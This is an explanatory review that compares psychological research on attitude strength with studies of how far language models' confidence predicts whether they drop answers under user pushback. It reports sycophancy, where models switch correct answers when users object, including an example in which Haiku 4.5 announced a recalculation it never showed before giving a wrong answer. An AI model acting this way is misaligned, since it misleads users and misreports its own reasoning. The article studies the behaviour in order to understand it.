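# Confidence and attitude strength as predictors of resistance to pressure in people and language models

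## What attitude strength, confidence and pressure mean

Attitude strength is the degree to which a person's opinion lasts, resists change and influences what the person thinks and does. Social psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by looking for features of an opinion that predict whether it will survive a challenge, such as how sure the person feels about it. More recently, researchers who study language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) have found that a model may drop a correct answer when the user objects. They want to know whether the model's confidence predicts which answers it drops.

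In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch placed one real participant in a group whose other members had secretly agreed to give the same wrong answer about the lengths of lines. In a description reprinted in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Asch wrote that the participant would look bewildered, fidget, tilt his head and sometimes stand up to see the card better. Some participants then gave the group's answer. The Psychologist reports that many of them said in interviews that they had gone along out of awkwardness and had felt certain throughout that the group was wrong.

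Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, showed Anthropic's Sonnet 5 a short account by a narrator who had poured water on a man's open wound to clean it, and asked whether this was morally wrong or acceptable. The model answered "acceptable" in all 21 separate runs. They then replayed one of those answers and added a single line from the user: "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." The model switched to "wrong". When they replayed the same exchange without the line, it kept "acceptable".

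Asch's participants felt certain and the model had never answered otherwise, yet both changed their answers. Two cases prove little, and Huang and Zhang chose the model's case from replays that ended in a switch. The broader question is whether certainty, importance and depth of thought predict which opinions people keep, and whether any measure of a model's confidence predicts which answers it keeps. For both people and models, the outcome depends on how firmly they hold an answer and how strong the challenge is, and a count of changed answers alone does not separate the two.

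### Attitudes and what makes them strong

Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, such as a politician, a brand, a painting or a law. The evaluation may be favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Asch's participants were instead making a factual judgment about the length of lines, which can be checked with a ruler. Most of the models in experiments on pressure also make factual judgments. When someone changes an attitude, a researcher usually cannot call the change a mistake.

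*Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) lists four marks of strong attitudes: they resist change, persist over time, influence thought and influence behaviour. For example, a voter who strongly favours a candidate is unmoved by an attack advertisement (resistance), still favours him a year later (persistence), reads a news story about his finances charitably (influence on thought), and turns out to vote (influence on behaviour). A persistent attitude can seem resistant when nobody has challenged it. Tormala and Rucker recall William McGuire's work in the 1960s on truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth every day. People endorsed these truisms in extreme terms but gave way easily to arguments against them, because they had never had to defend them.

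Attitude strength is defined partly by resistance to persuasion, so saying that strong attitudes resist persuasion explains nothing. An informative claim must relate resistance to some other property of the attitude, one that researchers can measure before the challenge. Tormala and Rucker treat certainty, importance and similar properties as predictors of strength rather than as strength itself. These properties correlate only modestly with one another, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

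*Attitude certainty* is how sure a person is of an attitude. Its two components are clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that it is the right attitude to have. For example, someone can be sure that he dislikes opera without thinking that people who like it are wrong. *Attitude importance* is how much a person cares about the attitude, and it tends to rise when the issue involves self-interest, core values or a group the person belongs to. *Elaboration* is how much a person thinks about the merits of an issue when forming or defending an attitude. Someone who reads both sides of a planning dispute and argues it through elaborates more than someone who takes a neighbour's word for it.

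Four further properties turn up regularly beside these:

- Knowledge is the amount of information a person has about the issue.
- Accessibility is the speed with which the attitude comes to mind when its object appears.
- Ambivalence is the presence of favourable and unfavourable reactions to the same thing, or the feeling of being torn between them.
- Extremity is the distance of the attitude from neutral.

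Most properties of attitude strength have an objective and a subjective version. A researcher can count the facts a person produces about nuclear power, or ask how well informed the person feels, and Tormala and Rucker report that the two often correlate weakly. The review *Attitude Strength* (2023) holds that every strength property can be measured both ways and that both measures are useful. Elaboration also has both versions, since people can believe they have thought hard about something when they have not.

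### Reading a model's confidence

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. For scores *z*, the probability of option *i* is

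$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, use this on multiple-choice questions. They end the prompt with "Answer:", read the scores of the option letters at that point, and apply softmax to those letters alone. If the scores for A, B, C and D are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the probabilities are about 85% for A, 12% for B and just under 2% each for C and D.

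A is about 7.4 times as probable as B. The natural logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is 2, which equals the difference between their scores, so the scores of C and D don't affect it. When A is the model's own answer and B is a rival, this difference is the *margin*. (Yao and colleagues call it the gap, or firmness.) If a user then suggests B and the scores move to 4 for A and 3.5 for B, the margin falls from 2 to 0.5. This drop of 1.5 is the *push*. The answer is still A, because B can overtake A only if the push is larger than the margin. Log-odds also show differences that are hard to see in probabilities. With two options, probabilities of 99% and 99.99% look nearly the same, but they correspond to margins of 4.6 and 9.2.

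What a given probability means depends on how the model was trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing documents but has no settled habit of acting as an assistant. It learns that habit in *post-training*, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, followed by preference optimisation, which favours the responses that raters prefer. Every ordinary chatbot is a post-trained model. Some developers also publish the intermediate versions, which allowed Yao and colleagues to follow five model families from base to release. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions among 56 models. Post-training typically increases a model's margins far more than its accuracy,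 so a probability of 95% from a chatbot doesn't mean the same thing as 95% from its base model.

Researchers read a model's confidence in three main ways.

*Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to an answer when it is about to write it, as in the example above. It is easiest to measure when the answer is one letter. Yao and colleagues checked this measurement by letting the models continue writing, and with two exceptions the letter that followed matched it at least 98.5% of the time. Longer answers are harder to score because the probabilities of many tokens must be combined into one number. Ten tokens at 90% each give 35% when multiplied, but their geometric mean is 90%. *I-CALM* (2026) lists the choice of combination rule among the weaknesses of such scores, along with the length and wording of the answer. Outsiders also often cannot access a commercial model's token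 probabilities.

*Sampling consistency* is the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the same answer. Runs differ because a chatbot normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities. The method works on any model that one can query many times, but a finite number of runs gives only an estimate. Huang and Zhang point out that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a 13% chance of the opposite answer on each run, so Sonnet 5's answers about the wound may have been a little less consistent than the count suggests. A model can also make the same mistake every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew three extra answers per trivia question. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers agreed with the original.

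*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model reports when asked. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks it to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without giving its reasoning. This is the closest equivalent to asking a person how sure they are, and the answer is similarly sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, the reported confidence changed by four to eight percentage points on average. High stated confidence also doesn't guarantee resistance. De Marez and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 switched answers despite a stated confidence of 98.9%.

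A hybrid method is to ask the model whether its answer is true, then read the probability of the token "True" from the scores instead of relying on the model's written reply. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses this method and adds up the probabilities of the common spellings of "True" and of "False" so that a capital letter or a leading space does not distort the result.

### Kinds of pressure

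An *argument* gives reasons that bear on the question, such as an overlooked fact or a flaw in a calculation, and it is sensible to give way to a good one. *Advice* supplies another person's or model's answer, sometimes with information about how reliable that adviser is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), the adviser is a second model of stated accuracy, which either agrees or disagrees with the first model's answer. *Majority* pressure comes from the number of people on the other side. Its effect is hard to interpret because agreement among several independent observers is evidence, but standing alone against them is also uncomfortable.

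Experiments on chatbots often use even simpler forms of pressure. A *bare challenge* is an objection that gives neither a reason nor another answer. Huang and Zhang use "Are you sure?" and "I don't think your answer is right." An objection with a *named alternative* states a particular other answer, as the user did in the wound case. The difference is clear when a question has four options, but when there are only two, disputing one answer implies the other, so the objections differ only in whether the user states that other answer outright.

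The social framing of a claim can vary independently of its content. De Marez and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to an expert, a random person, a majority or the user at four levels of sureness, and in one condition offered a bribe for it. As a control, they mentioned a professor or a child who endorsed no answer. Yao and colleagues used the sentence "One of the listed options is B" as a similar control, because mentioning a letter in the prompt slightly raises that letter's probability. They also distinguish a claim included in the prompt before the model answers from an objection made afterwards.

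Some answers change without pressure, just because someone asked twice. Huang and Zhang therefore replay every exchange with the user's line deleted, and subtract the share of answers that change in this control from the share that change under pressure. On their longest arithmetic problems, the model Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control.

### Flips, compliance and changes of mind

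A *flip* is a change of answer after pressure. It is *harmful* if the model or person gives up a right answer, and a *correction* if a right answer replaces a wrong one. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, so a correction is not sycophantic, although it counts toward the same flip rate. The wound case is neither harmful nor a correction, because it has no answer key. Another of Huang and Zhang's transcripts contains a harmful flip. Haiku 4.5 had rightly answered that a running total would end up below 93.5. After a fairly confident user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation but showed no work and changed its answer to 94.

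Asch's interviews point to a further distinction between *public compliance*, which is giving the answer that others want to hear while privately keeping one's own, and *private change*, which is coming to believe the new answer. Both look the same when the person changes their answer. A researcher can try to tell them apart by questioning the person alone afterwards, but people have reasons to distort that report too. For example, someone who gave in may prefer to say that they knew better all along.

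The later interview is of little use with a model, because a fresh conversation starts from the same trained network with no memory of the objection. It would show the original tendency whatever happened under pressure. Yao and colleagues define compliance without reference to private belief. A model that treats an objection as evidence should give up loosely held answers more readily than firmly held ones. They call the behaviour compliance when a model gives up both about equally often.

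### Scoring a predictor

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model is right on 57% of questions and reports 57% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

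The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well confidence separates answers that flip from answers that hold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that flipped had lower confidence than a randomly chosen answer that held, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three answers with confidences of 60%, 70% and 95% flipped and two with 80% and 90% held, the flipped answer had the lower confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

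Many papers report an AUROC for correctness, which compares right answers with wrong ones. These figures do not transfer to flips, but they show that the three readings can differ widely and that none is best for every model. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, reported top confidence on nearly 98% of questions. Its stated confidence scored 0.554, and the spread of its token probabilities scored 0.701. Ten repeated runs scored 0.999, but that figure comes from counting how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key, so it could not be used as an advance warning. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite order in two other model families, with stated confidence above 0.93 and agreement among samples below 0.8.

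Many studies report a trend across bins instead of an AUROC. They sort items by confidence, average the flip rate within each group and plot the averages. The trend can look nearly perfect even when single items are hard to predict, because averaging hides the variation among individual answers. For example, 1,000 answers might be split into five equal groups, from most to least confident, with flip rates of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The correlation between the groups' confidence rank and flip rate is perfect, but the AUROC computed from the groups is only about 0.63, and 70% of the answers hold even in the least confident group. The figures in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) partly fit this pattern. Correct answers in the lowest third of confidence flipped most often under repeated attack, but their flip rate was only 9.3%.

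## Why confidence should protect an answer, and when it should not

Someone who is nearly sure of an answer usually has more evidence for it than someone who is guessing, so it should take more evidence to change their mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this and shows when a confident person should change their answer. Psychologists explain people's actual resistance differently, and some of their explanations have little to do with evidence.

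### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and someone favours A. Then a colleague objects. Call the objection *E*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after the objection is

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E)}$$

where *P(E | A)* is the probability that the colleague would object in this way if A were right. The same formula holds for B. Dividing the first by the second removes *P(E)*, and taking natural logarithms turns the products into a sum:

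$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\ln\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The first term on the right is the margin, *m*. The second is the weight of the evidence, which is negative when the objection is more likely if B is right. In that case, its size, *s*, is the push that the objection deserves, and the log-odds after the objection are *m − s*. When *s* is greater than *m*, the log-odds fall below zero and the answer should flip.

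For example, probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B give a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. A push of 1.5 means the objection is about 4.5 times as likely if B is right as if A is right. It lowers the log-odds to 0.7, a probability of about 0.67 for A, so the person should be less sure but keep the answer. A push of 3 means the objection is about 20 times as likely if B is right. The probability of A drops to about 0.31, and the person should switch. The same push makes more difference to people who were less sure to begin with. A push of 1.5 takes one person from 99% to 96% but another from 60% to 25%.

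How large a push an objection should give depends on how much more often the objector would raise it when the answer is wrong than when it is right. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question is no evidence of an error and should give no push. If the user asks it after 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, it is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. The push should then be ln 3, or about 1.1, in log-odds, which is enough to overturn a two-option answer only if confidence was below 75%. Asking again adds little unless the user has learned something new. When an experimenter states how accurate an adviser is, we can calculate how large the push should be and compare it with the actual push.

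With more than two options, the margin that matters is the answer's lead over the option the challenge favors. Suppose two models both give 55% to A, but the first gives 15% to each of three other options, while the second gives 43% to B and 1% to each of the other two. The first model has a margin of 1.3 over B and the second has a margin of only 0.25, so a push of 1 towards B flips the second model's answer but not the first's.

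The flip condition holds for any language model, rational or not, because the push is defined as the measured drop in the margin. Rationality affects only the size of the push, since an irrational model might react as strongly to a user's guess as to a proof. De Marez and colleagues use the condition with this definition of the push. They also present each question with the right answer in both positions and average the two margins, because models tend to favour one position.

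A larger margin doesn't guarantee that an answer survives a challenge, because the push might grow with the margin. If a challenge always removed 1.2 times the margin, every answer would flip, and if it always removed half the margin, none would. Confidence wouldn't predict which answers flip in either case. Confidence protects an answer only if the push stays about the same or grows more slowly than the margin as confidence rises.

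### Equal flip rates with different causes

Four imaginary models each give five correct answers. For simplicity, a challenge pushes equally hard on all of any given model's five answers.

| Model | Margins of the five answers | Push | Flips | Flips if the push doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 0.5, 1, 6, 7, 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
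| Z | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3.2 | 2 | 4 |

W, X, Y and Z all have a flip rate of 40%. X has larger margins than W on three answers, but those answers were never close to flipping. Y has the same margins as W and reacts less to the challenge. Z's margins are twice as large as W's, but it also reacts twice as much. Doubling the push reveals the differences between W, X and Y, but W and Z still flip equally often and can be distinguished only by their scores.

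De Marez and colleagues split the difference between two models into a part due to margin and a part due to push. After the original challenge, W's third answer has a margin of 0.4 left and Z's has 0.8. Z is 0.4 ahead because it gains 2 from its larger starting margin and loses 1.6 to its larger push. This split matters for making models more robust, because training that widens margins may not reduce pushes.

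The same ambiguity affects studies of people. A juror who abandons a firm view after hearing a recorded confession and a juror who drops a hunch because the foreman frowned would each count as one change of mind. The ambiguity is harder to resolve in people because researchers can't read their log-odds directly. Psychologists instead ask people how firmly they hold a view, and they control the strength of the challenge by writing it themselves.

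### When a confident answer should give way

Strong evidence should overturn even a confident answer. Bayes' rule also assumes that the starting confidence is justified. Suppose a model gives 99% to each answer in a set of two-option questions but is right on only 80% of them. After a deserved push of 3 in natural log-odds against one of these answers, the model would still put 83% on it, whereas starting from the accurate 80% would leave only 17%. Overconfidence therefore leads the model to keep an answer that is probably wrong.

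Overconfidence can still be useful against challenges that should not change an answer. De Marez and colleagues point out that training a model to be less overconfident would shrink the margins that help it withstand social pressure. The model could then become easier to sway even if its accuracy stayed the same, and the problem would not show up in its calibration scores. They leave open whether this happens in practice.

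Confidence also gives little protection when a challenge removes its basis. A traveller may be 99% sure that a train leaves at nine because the timetable lists it. If a stranger says the timetable is last year's, the traveller should lose most of that confidence at once, even if it had started at 99.9%. High confidence is fragile when it rests on a single source, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether it does.

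Finally, the rule describes belief, and people don't always say what they believe. Suppose someone finds contradicting the group so unpleasant that they will say A only when at least 70% sure of it, a threshold of 0.85 in log-odds. In the earlier example, a push of 1.5 left a probability of 0.67, so this person would now say B while still thinking A more likely. This is called public compliance, and it happens when the push exceeds the margin minus 0.85. Some of Asch's participants reported that they had felt certain throughout, so they would need a threshold much higher than 70% to fit this description.

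### Why people resist

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1986 *elaboration likelihood model* relates resistance to the amount of thought behind an attitude. In *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, Briñol and Petty (2015) describe a continuum from the central route, where people weigh the merits of the arguments, to the peripheral route, where they rely on a quick cue, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Elaboration strictly means adding something of one's own to the information, but Briñol and Petty use the word for thinking in general.

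In a 1981 study, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman gave students a message supporting a new exam policy. Some students read that the policy would start the next year, and so affect them, while others read that it would start in ten years. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak and whether the source was an expert. Students who expected to be affected found the strong arguments more persuasive than the weak ones, and the source's expertise made no difference. When the policy was ten years away, only the source's expertise affected how persuasive students found the message.

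The two routes can produce equally favourable attitudes, but Briñol and Petty report that attitudes formed through more thought last longer and resist later attacks better. This is probably because thinking leaves people with reasons that support one another and come to mind easily. Tormala and Rucker similarly describe a strong attitude as a set of many tight and mostly consistent associations. In their example, a person has many such associations with Susan, a woman they know first-hand, but only a few weak and conflicting ones with a new policy on weekend community service. A stock of reasons widens the margin, and it also reduces the push by helping the person answer objections.

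Thinking hard during the challenge can instead make people less resistant, if the objection is strong. Briñol and Petty note that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive, because it interrupts the favourable thoughts they provoke, and makes weak arguments more persuasive, because it interrupts criticism. Thinking hard therefore protects people against weak arguments more reliably than against strong ones, as it should.

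In the *metacognitive* account, a person first has a reaction and then a sense of whether that reaction is right. Briñol and Petty call the second step validation, and hold that people discard thoughts they doubt or dislike. The sense of being right need not come from evidence. People who nod while considering strong arguments are more persuaded than people who shake their heads. With weak arguments the effect reverses, because nodding then makes people more confident in their criticisms.

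*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on attitude certainty, treats certainty as a label of this kind that people attach to their attitudes. It suggests three ways in which certainty could produce resistance:

- People who are certain may require more evidence before they change their minds.
- They may look harder for faults in the opposing case.
- They may pay less attention to it, because they feel no need for more information.

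Bayes' rule recommends requiring more evidence to change a more confident belief. Finding fault with evidence or ignoring it weakens its effect however good it is, so these responses would protect a wrong attitude as well as a right one. The review also cites Wu and Shaffer (1987), who asked people to choose between two peanut butters. Those who tasted them were more confident in their preference than those who only inspected the packaging. Tasting is a good basis for confidence, but a poor basis such as nodding might produce the same rating on a questionnaire. It is also disputed whether certainty always hardens an attitude. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that it amplifies whatever effect the attitude already tends to have.

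In the *motivational* account, people defend an attitude because they care about it, and they can come to care more about it without any new evidence. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment by Boninger and colleagues (1995) in which participants imagined and then drew either a car accident or a vacation that went badly. Those who had imagined the accident rated traffic safety as more important to them.

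Eaton and colleagues contrast importance with knowledge, drawing on work by Visser and colleagues (2007). When people encountered conflicting evidence about a policy, those who knew more about it tended to become more moderate, while those who cared more tended to move less. Importance also predicted how badly people reacted to a speech against their view and how much further information they wanted, but knowledge predicted neither. Eaton and colleagues conclude that knowledge gives people abilities and importance gives them motives. These motives are partly defensive, but people who care about an issue also process information about it more deeply, and may end up with better reasons. Still, for someone who wants to be accurate, caring about an answer is a reason to check it rather than to believe it.

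### The circularity objection

Attitude strength is defined partly by resistance, so it is circular to infer strength from the same behaviour that strength is supposed to explain. Miller and Peterson (2004) describe an example from political science in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*. If researchers infer how important an issue is to voters from how much it affects their votes, they can't then use that importance to explain why the issue affects their votes.

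*Right vs. Right* (2024) uses a similar measure for language models. It gives models scenarios in which two values conflict, then tells them to favour the value they did not choose. It calls a model rigid if its decision stays the same. Rigidity in this sense describes resistance, but it could also predict it if researchers measured it on one set of scenarios and used it to forecast behaviour on another set, or under another kind of pressure.

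Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in a review also titled *Attitude Strength*, avoid this circularity as Tormala and Rucker do, by separating the features that define strength from the attributes that might predict it. Miller and Peterson report that Krosnick and Petty sorted such attributes into four groups in 1995. The groups are aspects of the attitude itself, such as extremity; the structure around it in memory, such as knowledge; the person's beliefs about it, such as certainty and importance; and the process that formed it, such as elaboration. Researchers can measure attributes from all four groups without observing resistance.

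These attributes sometimes fail to predict strength, which is good evidence that they are not just other words for resistance. Luttrell and Sawicki describe conditions in which the attributes don't predict strength or even predict its opposite. Siev and Petty (2026), in *Attitude strength and consumer behavior*, report recent evidence that the usual effects of certainty and ambivalence can reverse, and the 2023 review *Attitude Strength* suggests that some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones.

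Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, measured eight predictors of attitude strength, including certainty, importance and elaboration. They tested these against two defining features of strength, stability over time and the link between attitudes and behaviour. Neither outcome is resistance to a challenge, so a predictor that did well in their study might still be poor at predicting whether someone resists an argument.

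Researchers also need to keep the predictors separate, because an index that combines them can't show which one protects the attitude. Eaton and colleagues describe an analysis by Visser (1998) of attitudes to capital punishment and abortion. An exploratory factor analysis, which groups measures that correlate with each other, put importance and knowledge in the same cluster. But when Visser tested directly whether a single factor could account for both, the fit was poor, with error values of 0.37 and 0.39 on an index where 0.06 or lower is acceptable. With two factors, the values were 0.03 and 0.06. Eaton and colleagues argue that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes, and that psychologists should stop treating it as one thing.

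*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* reports that people who believe they have resisted a strong message become more certain of their attitude. If a researcher asks about certainty only after the challenge, the people who resisted may therefore be more certain even if certainty did not help them resist.

Measurements on models have a subtler problem. Researchers calculate the push by subtracting the later margin from the earlier one, so if a quirk of wording makes the earlier reading too high by 1, the push also comes out too high by 1. Answers with large margins will then seem to be pushed further even when the challenge affects every answer equally. One remedy is to measure the starting margin with two differently worded prompts, then sort the answers by one reading and calculate the push from the other.

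### Counterparts in language models

Certainty is the easiest human attribute to match in a language model, because people's certainty and a model's stated confidence are both measured by self-report. Token probability and sampling consistency more closely resemble what Miller and Peterson call *operative* measures, which come from the process of responding and require no self-assessment. A common operative measure in people is response time, which psychologists use to measure accessibility. Token probability may resemble accessibility as much as it resembles certainty, because accessibility reflects how strongly memory links an object to an evaluation. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* holds that certainty in people has no objective measure.

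These measures are not interchangeable. Holbrook and Krosnick (2003), cited by Miller and Peterson, compared self-reports with operative measures of knowledge, ambivalence and accessibility. The two kinds of measure were virtually uncorrelated and predicted different outcomes. The same could be true of a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities. Asking a model for its confidence may also change how it responds to pressure, since *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that models became easier to persuade when asked for confidence scores.

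Ambivalence and knowledge also have rough counterparts in language models. A model that gives high probability to two opposite answers resembles a person with mixed reactions, although a small margin between the answers could also mean that the model lacks knowledge about the question. Researchers can estimate knowledge separately by letting the model answer in its own words. De Marez and colleagues did this and kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in 20 free attempts. The model answered most of these questions reliably, with a median of 19 correct attempts out of 20.

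The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is the best candidate for an equivalent of elaboration. Researchers can remove this reasoning, ask for more of it or measure its length, though length is a crude measure because a long passage may repeat itself or never address the merits of the question. A model can also announce reasoning that it doesn't carry out, as Haiku 4.5 did with its promised recalculation. A person who has thought through an issue can recall the reasons months later, but a model's written reasoning can help it against a later objection only if the text is still in the conversation or the model can produce the same reasons again.

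Importance may have no counterpart in language models. One could ask a model to rate how much it cares about an answer, but it is unclear what the rating would measure. The closest studies infer preferences from choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 language models choose between tasks and also perform them, so that the choices had consequences. They found stable preferences, such as one for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and these were stronger in more capable models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much extra a model would pay for a feature from its choices among options at different prices. The estimates depended on wording. Removing the positive description of club access halved the value that the model seemed to place on it.

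Liking one task more than another is different from caring about an opinion, and a value that halves when the description changes is a doubtful measure of either. I know of no study that measures how important an opinion is to a model and then tests whether that importance predicts resistance to pressure. Such a study could measure what a model would give up to keep a particular statement in a text it is writing, and challenge the statement only afterwards. The measure would have to come from choices the model makes without pressure, because its refusal to drop the statement under pressure is the outcome to be predicted.

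## Surveys and correlational studies of attitude strength

In most studies of strong attitudes, researchers ask people for an opinion and for ratings of it, such as how certain they are and how important it is to them. Later they ask for the opinion again, sometimes after presenting an argument against it, and check whether people who gave higher ratings changed their opinions less. Because the ratings come first, resisting that argument can't be what made people certain. But the researchers don't change how certain people are, so the results can show that certainty predicts resistance but not that it causes it.

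### One attribute or several

People who call an issue important also tend to say they are sure about it, know a lot about it and have thought about it. Eaton and colleagues describe a long dispute between "lumpers", who treat these attributes as signs of one or two underlying qualities, and "splitters", who think each has its own causes and effects. Lumpers often average people's ratings of these attributes into a single index of strength.

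Visser's 1998 data on capital punishment and abortion show why both camps could claim support. In the exploratory factor analysis, each attribute has a loading on each factor, which is roughly its correlation with that factor. Eaton and colleagues give these loadings:

| Attribute | Factor I, capital punishment | Factor I, abortion | Factor II, capital punishment | Factor II, abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
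| Elaboration | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Importance | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Certainty | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Match between feelings and beliefs | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Extremity | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

On both issues, importance, knowledge and elaboration load mainly on one factor, and certainty and extremity load mainly on the other. But importance and certainty also load moderately on each other's factor. If the two factors are uncorrelated, multiplying two attributes' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives an estimate of the correlation between the two attributes. For importance and certainty, the estimate is about 0.63 on capital punishment and 0.58 on abortion. So people who care more about capital punishment tend to be surer about it, but each rating accounts for only about 40% of the variation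 in the other.

Visser found in the same data that a single factor fitted importance and knowledge poorly. Eaton and colleagues cite three other investigations from the 1990s that directly compared models that combined attributes with models that kept them separate but correlated, and the separate models also fitted better in each of these. They still doubt that more factor analysis will settle the question, because the answer depends on which version of the technique a researcher picks.

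They propose comparing the attributes' causes and consequences instead. Height and weight correlate among adults, but only weight responds to a diet, so a doctor who averaged the two would lose useful information. Two attitude attributes might likewise correlate strongly and still have different causes or effects.

Visser, Krosnick and Simmons (2003) studied the importance and certainty of people's policy attitudes around an election. People who were more certain of their attitudes were less likely to find any candidate acceptable except their favourite, but importance did not predict this. Both attributes predicted an intention to vote, but only importance predicted who actually voted. People who both cared about an issue and felt certain about it were especially likely to write to a public official or attend a political meeting.

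None of these outcomes measures resistance to an argument, though refusing to consider other candidates comes close. The turnout result shows the risk of relying on self-reports for both the predictor and the outcome. If the researchers had measured intentions to vote but not turnout, certainty and importance would have looked interchangeable.

Visser and Krosnick's study of attitudes over the life span also suggests that attitude strength is more than one quality. They found that the attributes of strength had different relationships with education, gender and race, which a single quality could not easily produce. Their findings on age were consistent with a single quality: middle-aged adults change their attitudes less readily than young and old adults do, and importance, certainty and perceived knowledge are all highest in middle age.

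### How the clusters relate to resistance

In *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes*, Pomerantz, Chaiken and Tordesillas (1995) measured certainty, importance, knowledge, extremity and ego involvement (how closely an issue relates to a person's sense of self). They then used a selective judgment task, in which people evaluate evidence for and against their own position. Someone who favours the death penalty might read one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't, then rate how convincing each is.

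The five attributes again formed two clusters: *commitment* to one's position, and *embeddedness*, the attitude's links to a person's self-image, values and knowledge. More committed people tended to think about and judge the evidence more selectively, and to polarise more, ending up further toward the side they already favoured. People with more embedded attitudes tended to think less selectively and to be more interested in further information, but also to have more selective memory. Both clusters were associated with stronger intentions to act on the attitude.

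Someone high in commitment and someone high in embeddedness might therefore both keep their opinion after reading the evidence, but for different reasons. The committed person criticizes the half that opposes their view. The person high in embeddedness considers the evidence more evenly and wants to read more, but may later remember a one-sided version. Averaging all five attributes would hide this difference, which matters in practice because a good new argument should have a better chance of persuading someone who seeks information than someone who mainly looks for flaws.

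Zuwerink and Devine (1996), in *Attitude Importance and Resistance to Persuasion*, examined how attitude importance makes people resist arguments against their view on whether gay people should be allowed to serve openly in the US military. Participants who considered their attitude important resisted the opposing message more. They also argued against it more in their own minds and had a more negative emotional reaction to it, and both responses partly explained their resistance.

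This role for feelings adds to the elaboration account, which would explain resistance through thoughts alone. A person who is irritated by a speaker may stop listening or refuse to concede even a good point. Irritation is also weak evidence of how good the person's own reasons are. But Zuwerink and Devine measured thoughts and feelings and did not manipulate them, so the order of events is uncertain. People might have decided not to change their minds and then produced criticisms to justify that decision.

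Their study linked importance to hostile thoughts, while Pomerantz and colleagues linked embeddedness to more balanced thinking. These results seem to conflict, but the tasks may explain the difference, since a speech against one's view is an attack and a pair of studies with opposite findings is more like a problem to work out. Embeddedness also differs from importance because it is a mixture that includes knowledge.

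### Stability without a known challenge

Researchers can follow far more people, over much longer periods, with surveys than in a laboratory. In *Attitude Importance and Attitude Change*, Krosnick (1988) used panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions more than once. Respondents' attitudes to government policies were more stable on issues they considered important.

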